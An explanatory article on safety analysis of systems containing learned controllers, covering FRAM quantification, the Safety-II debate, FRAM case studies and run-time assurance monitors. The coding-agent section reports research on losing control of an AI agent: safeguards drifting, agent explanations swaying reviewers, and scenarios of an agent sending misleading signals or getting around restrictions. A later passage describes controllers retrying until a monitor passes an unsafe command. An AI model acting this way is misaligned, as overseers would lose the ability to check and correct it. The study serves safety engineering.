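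### Putting numbers on FRAM

Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, mostly because nobody has a generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. Several researchers have proposed one. Patriarca and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing uncertain values at random many times and counting the results. Their case was the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. They modelled 24 functions and gave each coupling a score:

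$$\text{score} = V^T \times V^P \times a^T \times a^P \times e$$

$V^T$ rates timing from 1 (on time) through 2 (too early) and 3 (too late) to 4 (not at all). $V^P$ rates precision from 1 (precise) to 4 (wrong). The factors $a^T$ and $a^P$ are 2 if the coupling amplifies the variation, 0.5 if it damps the variation and 1 otherwise. The last factor, $e$, is at least 1 and grows as conditions worsen, for example when an air traffic controller is tired. The simulation drew the timing and precision scores 1,000 times from probability tables, and a coupling counted as critical if more than 5% of the results exceeded 24. That threshold corresponds to an output that is late (3) but acceptably precise (2), with one amplifying factor (2), in moderately difficult conditions (2).

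One coupling linked radio communication between pilots and controllers to the start of a runway crossing. It exceeded the threshold in no runs in the mildest of six scenarios, in 27.5% of runs in the next four, and in 77% in the worst, which included an external disruption such as a blackout. The researchers recommended checking whether pilots and controllers use standard phrases and full call signs in everyday work.

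The advice is reasonable, but three experts chose the scores and factors. Patriarca and colleagues present the result as support for an investigation, not a measurement, and say that real data could help to validate it. The scoring also gives a punctual but completely wrong output a 4 (1 times 4), the same as one that is slightly early and good enough (2 times 2). Even if both factors are amplifying, the punctual wrong output reaches only 16 in good conditions and never counts as critical. The scoring would therefore not flag a frozen network's confident mistakes.

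The simulation also does not reproduce resonance. It draws each function's variation from that function's own table, regardless of what has happened upstream, so in the warehouse a late cart would not make the controller drive faster. The researchers instead call a path resonant if several critical couplings lie next to each other. This identifies places to look but does not show that variation builds up along the path. *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017) describes a railway version that also takes its probabilities partly from expert judgement.

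Slater and Hill (2025), in *An "Intelligent" FMV (FRAM Model Visualiser)*, give each function a probability of success, so that engineers can get a figure for the whole system. A function succeeds if all the aspects it needs are present and it then does its own job:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{own job done}) \times \prod_i P(\text{aspect } i \text{ present})$$

This is an AND gate, and the calculation is a success tree with independent events. Swapping success for failure turns it into an ordinary fault tree. The calculation omits variability because it treats each function as either working or failing, an assumption that EUROCONTROL criticised in older methods. It would classify the trip on the busy afternoon in the warehouse as a success, because all four functions delivered their outputs.

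Slater and Hill test the formula on a chain of four safety barriers. They remark, with a question mark, that multiplying the probabilities of failure instead gives very different figures. The figures differ because the first product is the chance that all the barriers work, and the second is the chance that they all fail. If four barriers each fail once in ten demands, the first is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, and the second is one in 10,000. The first matters if the system needs every barrier, and the second if any one barrier is enough. A FRAM model does not record which is the case, so the analyst has to add that information, as a fault tree analyst does by choosing between AND and OR.

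Their inputs are typical industry values. A trip by a process control system fails about once in ten demands, and an operator who should intervene fails in 10% to 50% of cases. Figures for human error come from published tables, one of which gives a 0.003 chance of skipping a step in a procedure. The software also has a preset for functions performed by AI, although the sources Slater and Hill name cover protective equipment and human error. A generic value would be of little use for a learned controller, because its failure rate depends on its operating conditions, as the drone's did in the two towns.

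*The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) proposes a larger combination of methods. Fault trees and human-error methods supply baseline reliabilities, control theory supplies the structure, and FRAM shows how small variations spread. The paper has no worked case or data, so it is a research programme rather than a method that a safety team could apply.

Smith's thesis suggests that recorded behaviour is a sounder basis for numbers than opinion. After the interviews, he used data from an experiment in which people steered a simulated ship to manage ice. He measured the performance of the whole operation over time and displayed which functions were active at each moment, so that he could compare good runs with poor ones. Such data are easy to collect for a learned controller, since engineers can log every command and replay thousands of trips. They could then estimate directly how speed depends on delay,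 instead of asking experts to score the coupling as 1 or 2.

### The dispute over Safety-II

FRAM belongs to Safety-II, the school that studies how things go right. Hollnagel argues for it partly on statistical grounds. Nearly all work succeeds, so there are far more successes than failures to learn from. If both have the same sources, an analyst can learn about accidents without waiting for one.

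Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, rejects most of this in *Safety III* (2020). She first objects that Safety-I, the older approach that Hollnagel criticises, is a straw man. He says engineers believe that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. She writes that in 40 years in the field she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that if risk assessment rested on it, every assessment would conclude that the risk was zero. She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety, such as preventing falls, with the safety of engineered products, which has its own history and methods.

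Leveson then argues that Safety-II concentrates almost entirely on the behaviour of human operators, whereas flexibility and resilience have to be built into the whole system. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", particularly if it takes resources away from better methods, and associates it with industries that have many accidents and blame them on operators. She gives the name Safety-III to the systems approach that aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s, which she has extended.

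Part of this criticism is justified. Hollnagel's guide groups STAMP, the accident theory on which STPA rests, with methods that focus on why something has gone wrong. But an STPA analyst can examine a system that has never had an accident and in which no part has failed, so Hollnagel's picture of a search for broken components doesn't fit STPA, though it fits fault trees much better. The charge of blaming operators is weaker, because in his report for the Swedish regulator Hollnagel calls people's ability to adapt a strength and the main reason complex organisations work at all.

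Leveson is also puzzled that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing practice and then recommends keeping it and adding the study of success. This recommendation makes his position less radical and narrows the disagreement. If Safety-II is an addition, it is a step backward only where it displaces something better, so the dispute is about how a safety team should divide its time.

The warehouse gives some support to each side. Suppose that late carts, heavy carts and old position reports each occur independently on 10% of trips. All three would coincide once in 1,000 trips, and a collision would also need somebody to step out at that moment. An observer who watched 100 trips would see each variation about ten times and would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing all three together. So a day of watching normal work could reveal the danger long before the accident records did. But this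 works only for variation that is common enough to see. If the controller mistakes a person carrying a large mirror for an empty aisle, and nobody has yet carried a mirror there, normal operation shows no sign of the problem, and a tester would have to stage the scene to find it.

Leveson's point about operators also matters for learned controllers. By default, FRAM treats technology as stable and people as variable. An analyst who follows this default will study the loaders carefully and may put the controller in the background.

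The theory of emergence raises a separate difficulty. Hollnagel describes the outcomes of functional resonance as non-causal, but every link in the warehouse example, from the pile of orders to the braking distance, has an ordinary cause. No part is broken, however. Leveson and Thomas make the same observation about the Mars Polar Lander without rejecting causal explanation. The 2013 report goes further, claiming that nobody can describe all the couplings in such a system or anticipate more than the most regular events. If that were literally true, the third step of a FRAM analysis would find little. The more modest claim that harm can arise from variations nobody would call failures is enough to justify the method.

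Other critics, from within the FRAM community, are concerned with how the method is used. Sujan and Lounsbury, in *Maximizing the Impact of the FRAM*, report that teams struggle to turn findings into action, that support is hard to win because the results lack a clear link to risks, and that staff may already be doing what the analysis recommends. They propose strategies for putting the results into practice. The last problem may apply less to learned controllers, because a loader already knows that late carts are heavy, but the developers who trained the controller may well not.

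Slater (2025), in *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, agrees that practitioners use the method too little and proposes a standard reporting tool. The research literature is larger than this suggests. Patriarca and colleagues' review covers 193 documents, of which only 11% are purely theoretical. However, 13 of the 355 authors contributed to 80 of the documents, and the reviewers are experienced FRAM users. Most of these applications show that people can build FRAM models, which is weaker evidence for the method than finding a hazard or preventing an accident would be.

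The diagrams are another obstacle. FRAM software draws each function as a hexagon, with one aspect at each corner and lines for the couplings. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in a study of accident metaphors and their drawings, find the idea of resonance well suited to complex accidents but doubt that these pictures help people understand how an accident unfolds. Hollnagel answers that the model consists of the written descriptions, not the diagram. That may be enough for a model with four functions. Patriarca and Simone (2024), in *Conceptualization of a functional random walker for the analysis of socio-technical systems*, acknowledge that large models remain hard to analyse reliably, and they use network theory to trace how variability passes from one function to the next.

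## What FRAM has found in systems that contain AI

Researchers have applied FRAM to infusion pumps in intensive care, overtaking by automated cars, and an AI agent that writes software. None of these studies recorded what a learned controller did. The autonomous pumps existed only in scenarios, experts estimated the automated car's performance, and the account of the software agent came from published documents. The findings are therefore much better supported for the people and procedures around a controller than for the controller itself.

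### Infusion pumps in intensive care

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. An autonomous pump would adjust the rate itself, so its designers need to know what nurses do besides following the prescription. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss et al., 2020) examines existing practice in an intensive care unit, with no learned controller involved. People from nursing, medicine, pharmacy, IT and safety contributed to the analysis, which produced a model with seven functional areas. The analysis concentrates on contradictions staff must manage, such as conflicting rules, competing goals and too few people for the work. Furniss and colleagues call their approach non-normative, meaning they describe how practice varies without first deciding which variations are wrong.

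A hypothetical case shows why this could matter for an autonomous pump. Suppose a rule requires two nurses to check a drug before the infusion starts, but a patient's blood pressure is falling and the only other nurse is dealing with an emergency. The patient's nurse may start the drug and ask for the check afterwards. A pump built to the written rule would not start, while one trained on records of what nurses did might learn to skip the check on quiet days too.

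The University of York's project *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* studied autonomous pumps directly, but as a future technology. Its researchers described four ways of using the pumps, with different levels of automation, to explore how the people concerned saw risk, handover and incident investigation. They focused on the clinical system rather than the pumps themselves. They combined FRAM with a safety approach from NHS Digital and with SHERPA, which checks each step of a task against a list of typical human errors. The project made six recommendations to developers, healthcare providers and regulators. These came from the project as a whole, so it is hard to tell what FRAM contributed.

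In the invented case, SHERPA would also have found the late check, since its list of errors includes omitted checks and mistimed actions. But the two methods would probably lead to different designs. A SHERPA analyst, seeing an error, might recommend a pump that enforces the check, while a FRAM analyst would ask why the nurse acted that way and might recommend an emergency mode that starts the drug, marks it as unchecked and keeps prompting for the second nurse.

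*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) cites the infusion study as an example of reflexive FRAM, in which analysts use their own knowledge and experience to interpret how people cope. The paper contrasts this with computational FRAM, which treats variability as something an analyst can describe fairly objectively and perhaps measure. A reflexive analysis is hard to prove wrong, because two experienced analysts can reasonably interpret the same ward differently. A computational model makes predictions that other people can test, and the Munich studies of overtaking are a rare example of such a test.

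### Overtaking on a country road

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich argue that nobody knows how much safety a car would lose without its driver, because crash records leave out the accidents that drivers prevent. They were responding to a common argument for automated driving, that human error causes about 90% of crashes. Their paper *Safety of automated driving* (2020) proposed FRAM as a way to find out how much drivers contribute to safety, and tried it on overtaking on a country road. *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) followed with a detailed model of the same manoeuvre.

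In their scenario, a car tries to pass a slower one travelling at 80 kilometres per hour on a straight, dry road. A third car follows behind, and a line of cars approaches at 100 kilometres per hour. The researchers compared a human driver with a self-driving car, and assumed that all other drivers were human. They started from an existing task analysis of driving, based on sources such as the UK Highway Code, and added what ten people did and said in a driving simulator. Seven human factors experts then reviewed the model. The final version had 285 functions and 799 couplings.

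The ratings of human variability came from 30 people who drove in the simulator and 30 who rated their own driving in interviews. Most of the ratings came from the interviews, because the simulator could capture only a few functions, mostly physical actions such as steering. The researchers found too little public data on automated cars, so they asked twelve experts, most of them from the German car industry, how such a car would perform. They converted the ratings into scores, much as Patriarca and colleagues had done for runways, and weighted each function by how strongly it was connected to the rest of the model.

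The automated car did worse overall, with 25 functions of high variability by the study's threshold, against five for the human driver. Its riskiest functions were mostly perceiving and judging, such as watching oncoming traffic, while the human driver's were mostly actions, such as keeping a safe distance. Grabbe and colleagues concluded that the manoeuvre should not be fully automated for the time being. They proposed that the human do most of the following and passing, and the automation most of the swerving out, merging back and settling into the lane. They concede that this split could confuse drivers. Control would also pass between the human and the automation several times within one manoeuvre, including while the car was in the oncoming lane.

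The comparison has a flaw that could favour either side. The people interviewed about their own driving gave percentages, such as how often they kept their distance precisely or imprecisely. The experts instead chose the single most likely rating for the automated car, and the researchers pooled the answers of six experts for each function. Suppose both drivers perform a function precisely 90% of the time and imprecisely 10% of the time. On the study's scale, where precise scores 1 and imprecise scores 5, the human's score is

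$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

If all six experts correctly chose "precise" as the most likely rating, the automated car would score a perfect 1. But if three expected precise performance and three expected imprecise performance, it would score 3, even if it always performed the function the same way. Its score therefore partly measures how much the experts disagreed.

The human scores depend on how well people judge their own driving, which the researchers acknowledge is limited. None of the human driver's risky functions involved perception, yet according to accident research cited in the study, overtaking in unclear traffic is the second most common cause of fatal overtaking accidents (19%). The model matched the accident data better on the most common cause, overtaking despite oncoming traffic (42%), and the third, mistakes when merging back (14%).

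An analyst using any method would probably start with the function of monitoring oncoming traffic. FRAM showed how this function connects to the rest of the manoeuvre. The automated car has to perform it alongside five others, including judging the road conditions and the gap ahead of the slower car. Most of the five also vary a lot, and all of them feed into the decision to overtake. Mapping the couplings is a systematic way to find such dependences, which an analyst could then add to a fault tree or a Bayesian network.

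However, the map may not fit a learned controller. Grabbe and colleagues used the same functions for both drivers and derived them from human driving. A policy trained end to end has no separate function for judging how much time is left to pass, so engineers could not observe how that judgement varies. The ratings also reflect what engineers expected of automated cars in 2021. Driverless taxis have since built up a driving record, but mainly in cities, so it is little help with overtaking on country roads.

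### Testing the overtaking model on drivers

A later simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich tested some of the model's predictions on 40 human drivers. In some runs, the car ahead of the overtaking driver braked, accelerated and weaved. In others, the oncoming cars drove at 120 kilometres per hour instead of 100, which shortened the gaps between them. The researchers used the model's couplings to predict which of the overtaking driver's functions each change should affect directly. They compared those predictions with driving data, such as speed and distance, and with the drivers' ratings of their own timing and precision.

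The table gives results for the 20 drivers who were not under time pressure, in the conditions the researchers built the model for. The counts follow from the published rates and the list of wrong predictions.

| | Car ahead drives erratically | Oncoming cars drive faster |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change, and did | 22 | 5 |
| Predicted to change, but did not | 1 | 3 |
| Not predicted to change, but did | 5 | 4 |
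| Not predicted to change, and did not | 0 | 3 |
| Correct predictions | 79% | 53% |

When the car ahead drove erratically, 27 of the 28 functions changed, so predicting that all of them would change would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. All five functions that the model predicted would stay the same changed. With faster oncoming cars, five of the eight functions predicted to change did so, but so did four of the seven predicted to stay the same. The couplings gave the researchers hardly any help in predicting which functions would change.

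The researchers repeated the test with a truck ahead, in fog and rain, and with drivers under time pressure. Across the twelve combinations, the share of correct predictions ranged from 27% to 79%. Four combinations, all with the erratic car ahead, reached the 70% that the researchers had set as sufficient. They concluded that an analyst would have to adapt the model whenever conditions change.

The test may have detected change too easily. The researchers defined normal fluctuation by a 95% confidence interval around the average. Such an interval usually shows how precisely the average is known, and with 20 drivers it would be much narrower than the ordinary difference between one drive and the next. Functions could count as changed when drivers were only varying as usual, which might explain why nearly every function appeared to change. The researchers suggest that each driver should complete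 the normal runs at least twice, which would show how much people vary without any interference.

The experiment covered only two of the model's 210 foreground functions (the functions whose variability an analyst studies), yet it required nine test drives per person. The drivers were all human, so the half of the model that describes the automated car is still untested.

A separate question is whether FRAM is reliable, meaning that two analysts, or the same analyst twice, would build the same model. The Munich researchers knew of no formal test of this. They consider the usual test, in which people repeat the analysis, unsuitable for large models because the result depends so heavily on the analyst. They recommend combining documents, interviews and observation instead, and trying repeat tests on small models. But the dependence on the analyst is a reason to run the test, because a safety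 team needs to know, before relying on a model, whether another competent analyst would have built a different one.

The researchers conclude that experiments like theirs can help to calibrate a FRAM model but cannot validate it, and that the approach is inappropriate for final approval of safety-critical designs. FRAM can therefore help identify what to test, but the evidence in a safety case has to come from the tests themselves.

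### A coding agent inside an AI company

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes, runs and changes software on request. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI company could lose control of such an agent when using it on its own systems. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already has safeguards such as human review, restricted permissions and monitoring. AI companies do use such agents, but the researchers observed none at work and instead reconstructed a typical company from published safety frameworks, reports and regulations.

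Their FRAM model has six functions. A developer sets the task and submits the result, the agent writes and runs the code, automated checks and a human reviewer decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring system with human analysts examines the agent's activity afterwards. Two background functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies and permissions. The researchers looked for ways in which ordinary variation in these functions could weaken the safeguards without any of them failing, and kept four:

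- Controls drift together. Permissions, monitoring rules and review practices all loosen gradually under the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms.
- A new model replaces the old one, and the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the safeguards remain adjusted to its predecessor.
- The agent's work becomes the standard. As more of the company's code, tests and documentation comes from the agent, its mistakes can become part of what reviewers regard as normal.
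- Explanations influence reviewers. The agent supplies its reasons along with its code, and a reviewer who reads them may look for confirmation instead of judging the code independently.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first pattern matters. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, one faulty change in 1,000 gets past all three. If one check deteriorates until it misses 20%, two in 1,000 get through, and if all three do, eight in 1,000 get through. The team running each check would see only its own modest decline and might reasonably assume that the other two checks made up for it.

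Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to the same company, which shows what FRAM added. The STPA produced about 250 scenarios, grouped into some 30 types. One of its hazards is that safeguards no longer match the model's abilities, and another is that the agent has influenced the evaluation criteria. These correspond to the second and third patterns on the list. Its scenarios also include excessive trust in the agent, which is close to the fourth pattern. For these three patterns, FRAM mainly described how hazards that STPA also identified could develop in everyday work. The researchers present the two methods as complementary.

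FRAM contributed most to the pattern in which controls drift together. The STPA covers people who gradually become used to warning signs, but treats this as happening to one controller at a time. The FRAM diagram shows that the policy-setting function feeds all four working functions, so they can weaken at the same time and in the same direction. A fault tree analyst would recognise this as a common cause and could add it as an event. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees in advance, arguing that the method traces harm to failed parts and needs a clear triggering event, so the study cannot show what a fault tree would have found.

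### Technology that varies like a person

Hollnagel assumes by default that technology varies little, but Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption for the AI agent. They describe its output as varying often, widely and with the context, much like a person's. But the agent works at machine speed and on a much larger scale, without the accountability to colleagues or the awareness of the situation that restrain people. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither conventional technology nor human.

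Giving a learned controller the same rating as a person would be a poor solution. People differ, so a second reviewer may catch what a tired colleague misses, but copies of a learned controller share the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern that language models reviewing or monitoring the agent's work may overlook the same faults that the agent does.

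A general rating would also hide regularities, such as the link between delay and speed in the warehouse controller. It would make more sense to give separate ratings to a controller's random choices, its responses to particular inputs and the changes between its versions.

The team also had to change the model's boundary to capture the drift pattern. They had classed setting policies as a background function, with constant output. This is reasonable for a single coding task, but the drift takes weeks or months, so they had to move the function to the foreground. With the original boundary, they would have missed the pattern that made FRAM most useful here.

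The researchers acknowledge that they had only documents, so their model shows work as imagined, not work as done. They have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. They also acknowledge that another team working from the same sources might well draw different boundaries and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest couplings and candidate patterns, and warn that this may have influenced which ones they considered. They discarded two early patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

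A company could test these patterns against its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to permissions, the time between an alert and a response, and the volume of agent-written changes compared with the capacity of human reviewers. If exceptions accumulate while reviewers handle more changes each month, the safeguards may be drifting together. They also propose that regulators require these figures periodically, which makes sense because a description of the safeguards would look the same before and after the drift.

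The last limit would remain even with perfect records. FRAM assumes that people and systems do their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues state that this assumption fails if an agent deliberately works against its safeguards. None of their four patterns requires an agent to do so. Their STPA does include scenarios in which the agent sends misleading signals or gets around a restriction. STPA can cover these because the analyst can ask what happens under any command, whatever the reason for it, as the XQ-58A test team did.

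## Limiting the controller with a run-time monitor

The XQ-58A test team assumed that its neural networks could issue any command at any time, and concentrated on the limits around them. Control engineers call the general form of this idea run-time assurance. They leave the learned controller partly or wholly unassured and add a run-time monitor and a fallback controller, both simple enough to check. The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which let engineers upgrade control software on a running system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback can be less capable than the learned controller, because it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

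### From proposed command to override

In each cycle, the learned controller proposes a command and the monitor checks whether that command would keep the system inside a safe region. If so, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise the monitor overrides it, and the learned controller regains control when its proposals pass the check again.

The safe region has to exclude some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A drone flying at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but nothing can stop it in time. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore define the region by forecasting what the fallback could still achieve:

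$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta, x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T, x)\big) \right\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ is the state the system would reach if the fallback took over in state $x$ and ran for $\theta$ seconds. The function $h$ is zero or more wherever the system is within its limits. The function $h_b$ is zero or more in a small set of states where the fallback can hold the system indefinitely, such as level flight. If $h_I(x)$ is zero or more, the fallback can keep the system within its limits until it reaches one of these states.

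For the delivery drone, the fallback is full braking. Suppose the monitor has up-to-date readings and checks ten times a second. The drone is flying at 10 metres per second in the strong tailwind, where it needs 11.1 metres to stop, and it gets a metre closer to the wall between checks. At 13 metres, the monitor lets it fly on, because 12 metres will remain at the next check. At 12 metres, the monitor brakes, because only 11 metres would remain at the next check, which is too little to stop in. The drone stops 0.9 metres from the wall.

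Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe several ways for a monitor to step in. A switching monitor replaces the proposed command with a planned manoeuvre. A latched one then keeps control until the system meets set criteria, which prevents rapid changes back and forth. A filtering monitor makes the smallest correction that restores safety:

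$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x, u) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

The proposed command is $u_{\text{des}}$. Each constraint $BC_i$ caps how fast the system can approach one of its limits, and the cap falls to zero at the limit.

Singletary and colleagues' monitor blends the proposed command with the fallback's, increasing the fallback's share from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region. They tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. A pilot trying to break the limits is a fair substitute for a controller that might do anything, although a neural network can reverse its commands much faster. The evidence with a network in control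 comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that prevented a collision while a neural network flew a simulated X-62.

### Why the fault tree works again

A wrong command from the learned controller was the one event in the drone's fault tree that an analyst could neither break down nor reliably quantify. With a monitor in place, the analyst can assume that the controller gives a wrong command at every obstacle, which sets the probability of that event to 1. The collision probability is then the probability that the monitor fails to step in, 0.02 in the example.

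That is about 90 times the 0.00022 calculated earlier, so this monitor is too weak to support the safety claim on its own. But engineers can improve it by ordinary means, because its parts fail in known ways. Suppose a better version has a sensor that fails on one approach in 10,000, a computer that fails on one in 100,000 and brakes that fail on one in 10,000. The total is 0.00021, about the same as for the original design, and it does not depend on what the learned controller does.

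An analyst who assumes that the controller always errs also doesn't need to assume that the controller and the monitor fail independently. In the low-sun example, this gives a collision probability of 0.02, compared with the true value of 0.004. The estimate is too pessimistic, but it can't be too low, however often the two fail together.

These figures cover only breakdowns. The team must also show that the monitor's rule is correct, for instance that its braking distance allows for every approved wind condition. It is feasible to show this because the rule is short and based on known physics.

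Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety claim really is independent of the controller. The controller must have no route to the motors except through the monitor, and the designers must have shown that the fallback works from wherever it may have to take over. The monitor must also produce, at each step, a set of permitted commands that contains no unsafe one. The probability of ever breaking a safety limit is then bounded:

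$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

The monitor estimates a range of states that the system could be in, and $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside it. The probability that the check at step $t$ permits a command that is unsafe somewhere in that range is $\varepsilon_t$, which is zero if the check is a fixed calculation that rules out such commands. The remaining term, $\eta$, is the probability that the designers' proof doesn't hold in practice. No term describes the learned controller, and a worse controller would only trigger the fallback more often. A team can therefore retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, which would help a company that installs new driving software every month.

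Many monitors don't meet the condition on permitted commands because they test each proposal separately. Suppose such a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe commands, and the controller proposes another unsafe command after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This can happen without bad intent, and generative policies can easily retry because they sample their actions. Wan and colleagues propose determining the set of permitted commands without relying on anything the controller supplies. They also warn against waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence, because a controller that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

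### STPA of a neural-network wingman

A monitor adds its own hazards, and Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to look for them in a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filtering monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside the test range. A second monitor would hand control to an onboard safety pilot if the wingman exceeded limits on quantities such as speed and bank angle, and the pilot could take over at any time.

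Many of the resulting requirements concern the equipment around the network. The filter must correct commands that would break the minimum separation or take the aircraft out of its airspace, but its corrections must stay within what the airframe and the pilot can withstand. It should act only when necessary. If it can't produce a safe command, it must send an error signal that automatically transfers control to the pilot.

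The analysis also found problems that a list of component failures would probably omit. The crew may need to enter new range boundaries during the flight. If the wingman is already too close to a new boundary, no command can keep it inside, so the system has to check for this before passing the boundary to the filter. The two monitors can also interfere with each other. Unless the filter stays well within the second monitor's limits, a hard evasive turn could trip that monitor and end the test.

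In the study's control diagram, the network, the filter and the second monitor all receive the same position reports. If the lead aircraft reports a wrong position, the network and the filter will both act on it. Hobbs and colleagues require both aircraft to reject unreasonable values, which would catch a sudden jump of a kilometre but might miss a slow drift.

The independent check is the pilot's eyesight, and the plan allows flights only in daylight and good visibility. When the aircraft are close, the wingman should stay below the lead so that the pilot can see the lead aircraft. However, the study classes this as a "soft" constraint, which training encourages but the filter does not enforce. The network could therefore fly into a position that hides the lead aircraft from the pilot, who is the last safeguard. The study requires that the pilot know about this gap. It leaves the acceptable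 rates of missed and needless interventions for the designers to set later.

### Assuring the system instead of the AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers should often design the system to remain safe when the AI is wrong, instead of trying to show that the AI itself is safe. Testing alone can't provide enough confidence, and nobody can formally verify a large network, so insisting on a safe AI pushes engineers towards less capable kinds of AI.

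Their argument is strongest for a plant that already has a separate safety system, such as a nuclear power station. The team adds a learned controller beside the existing control software, and a monitor chooses between them in every cycle. If the learned controller performs badly, the existing software takes over, and if that fails too, the safety system shuts the plant down. The team only has to show that the new parts can't interfere with the safety system. In Winther and Fredriksen's terms, a bad controller is then a reliability problem, because it causes interruptions instead of accidents.

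Many systems have no separate safety system, and the existing control software also keeps them safe. In that case the team has to support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the system is leaving its bounds, and hands over before the system reaches an unsafe state.
- The existing software can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it takes over.
- Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can stop the existing software from doing so.

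Whether this is possible depends mainly on how fast the system changes. A heated tank leaves minutes for a handover, while a drone near a wall leaves a fraction of a second.

These claims fill in much of what Bragg and Habli left undeveloped in their safety case for a controller that keeps learning. The first two claims correspond to a safe transition and a fail-safe state. The monitor also makes nightly updates easier to justify, because it applies the same limits to every version of the policy. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that such a system can learn during operation.

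Their example of a car is less convincing. They would use AI for cruise control and blind-spot warnings, and leave lane keeping and collision avoidance to conventional technology. The car would stay in its lane by following a cable under the road, and avoid collisions by applying simple rules to radar or laser readings. But few roads have such a cable, and simple rules miss many kinds of crash. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at intersections. A simple emergency brake makes an AI-driven car safer, but it can't support a claim that the car is safe whatever the AI does. Such a claim is realistic for an unmanned aircraft that only has to stay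 inside a block of airspace, because conventional navigation can measure its position and conventional guidance can turn it back.

### Shared sensors and shared perception

If the controller and the monitor share a sensor, its failure can defeat both, as the drone's fault tree showed. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that sharing the software that interprets the sensors has the same effect. If that software fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that checks the planned path against its output will classify the path as clear. The monitor might therefore be unreliable even if engineers have verified all of its code.

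The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 illustrates how perception fails. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle, unknown and other, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same tracking would have had no correct path to check.

Separate sensors help only if they can tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any monitor:

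$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Suppose a drone faces either open air or a clean glass wall. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe command at the wall, and $\beta$ is the probability that it blocks the drone from flying on in open air. $\delta$ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the monitor lets the drone fly on in 99% of open-air cases, it will permit an unsafe command in at least 89% of cases at the wall, whatever rule it applies to the readings. The manufacturer can exclude places with glass walls from the operating conditions, or design the monitor to permit only commands that are safe in both situations, such as flying slowly, or to hand over to the fallback.

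Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of protection for cars, like those in nuclear plants. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. A car's main AI could similarly be backed up by a separate AI system used only for safety, preferably with its own perception, and by a conventional emergency brake. If the main AI took an object for a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the separate AI could change lanes before the brake, which can't recognise boxes, stopped the car abruptly. Nobody can show that the two AI systems fail independently, so the safety claim still depends on the brake. The separate AI makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate. The design is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem of the side collisions that simple brakes can't prevent.

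### Safe states, overrides and the cost of limits

The fallback has to end in a state that the system can sustain, and stopping doesn't always qualify. An aircraft that cuts its engines is in more danger than before, and a car that halts in a motorway tunnel may be hit from behind. For Singletary and colleagues' aircraft, the sustainable state is ordinary flight. If no such state exists, $h_b$ is negative everywhere and the safe region is empty, so designers can at least see that the approach won't work for their system.

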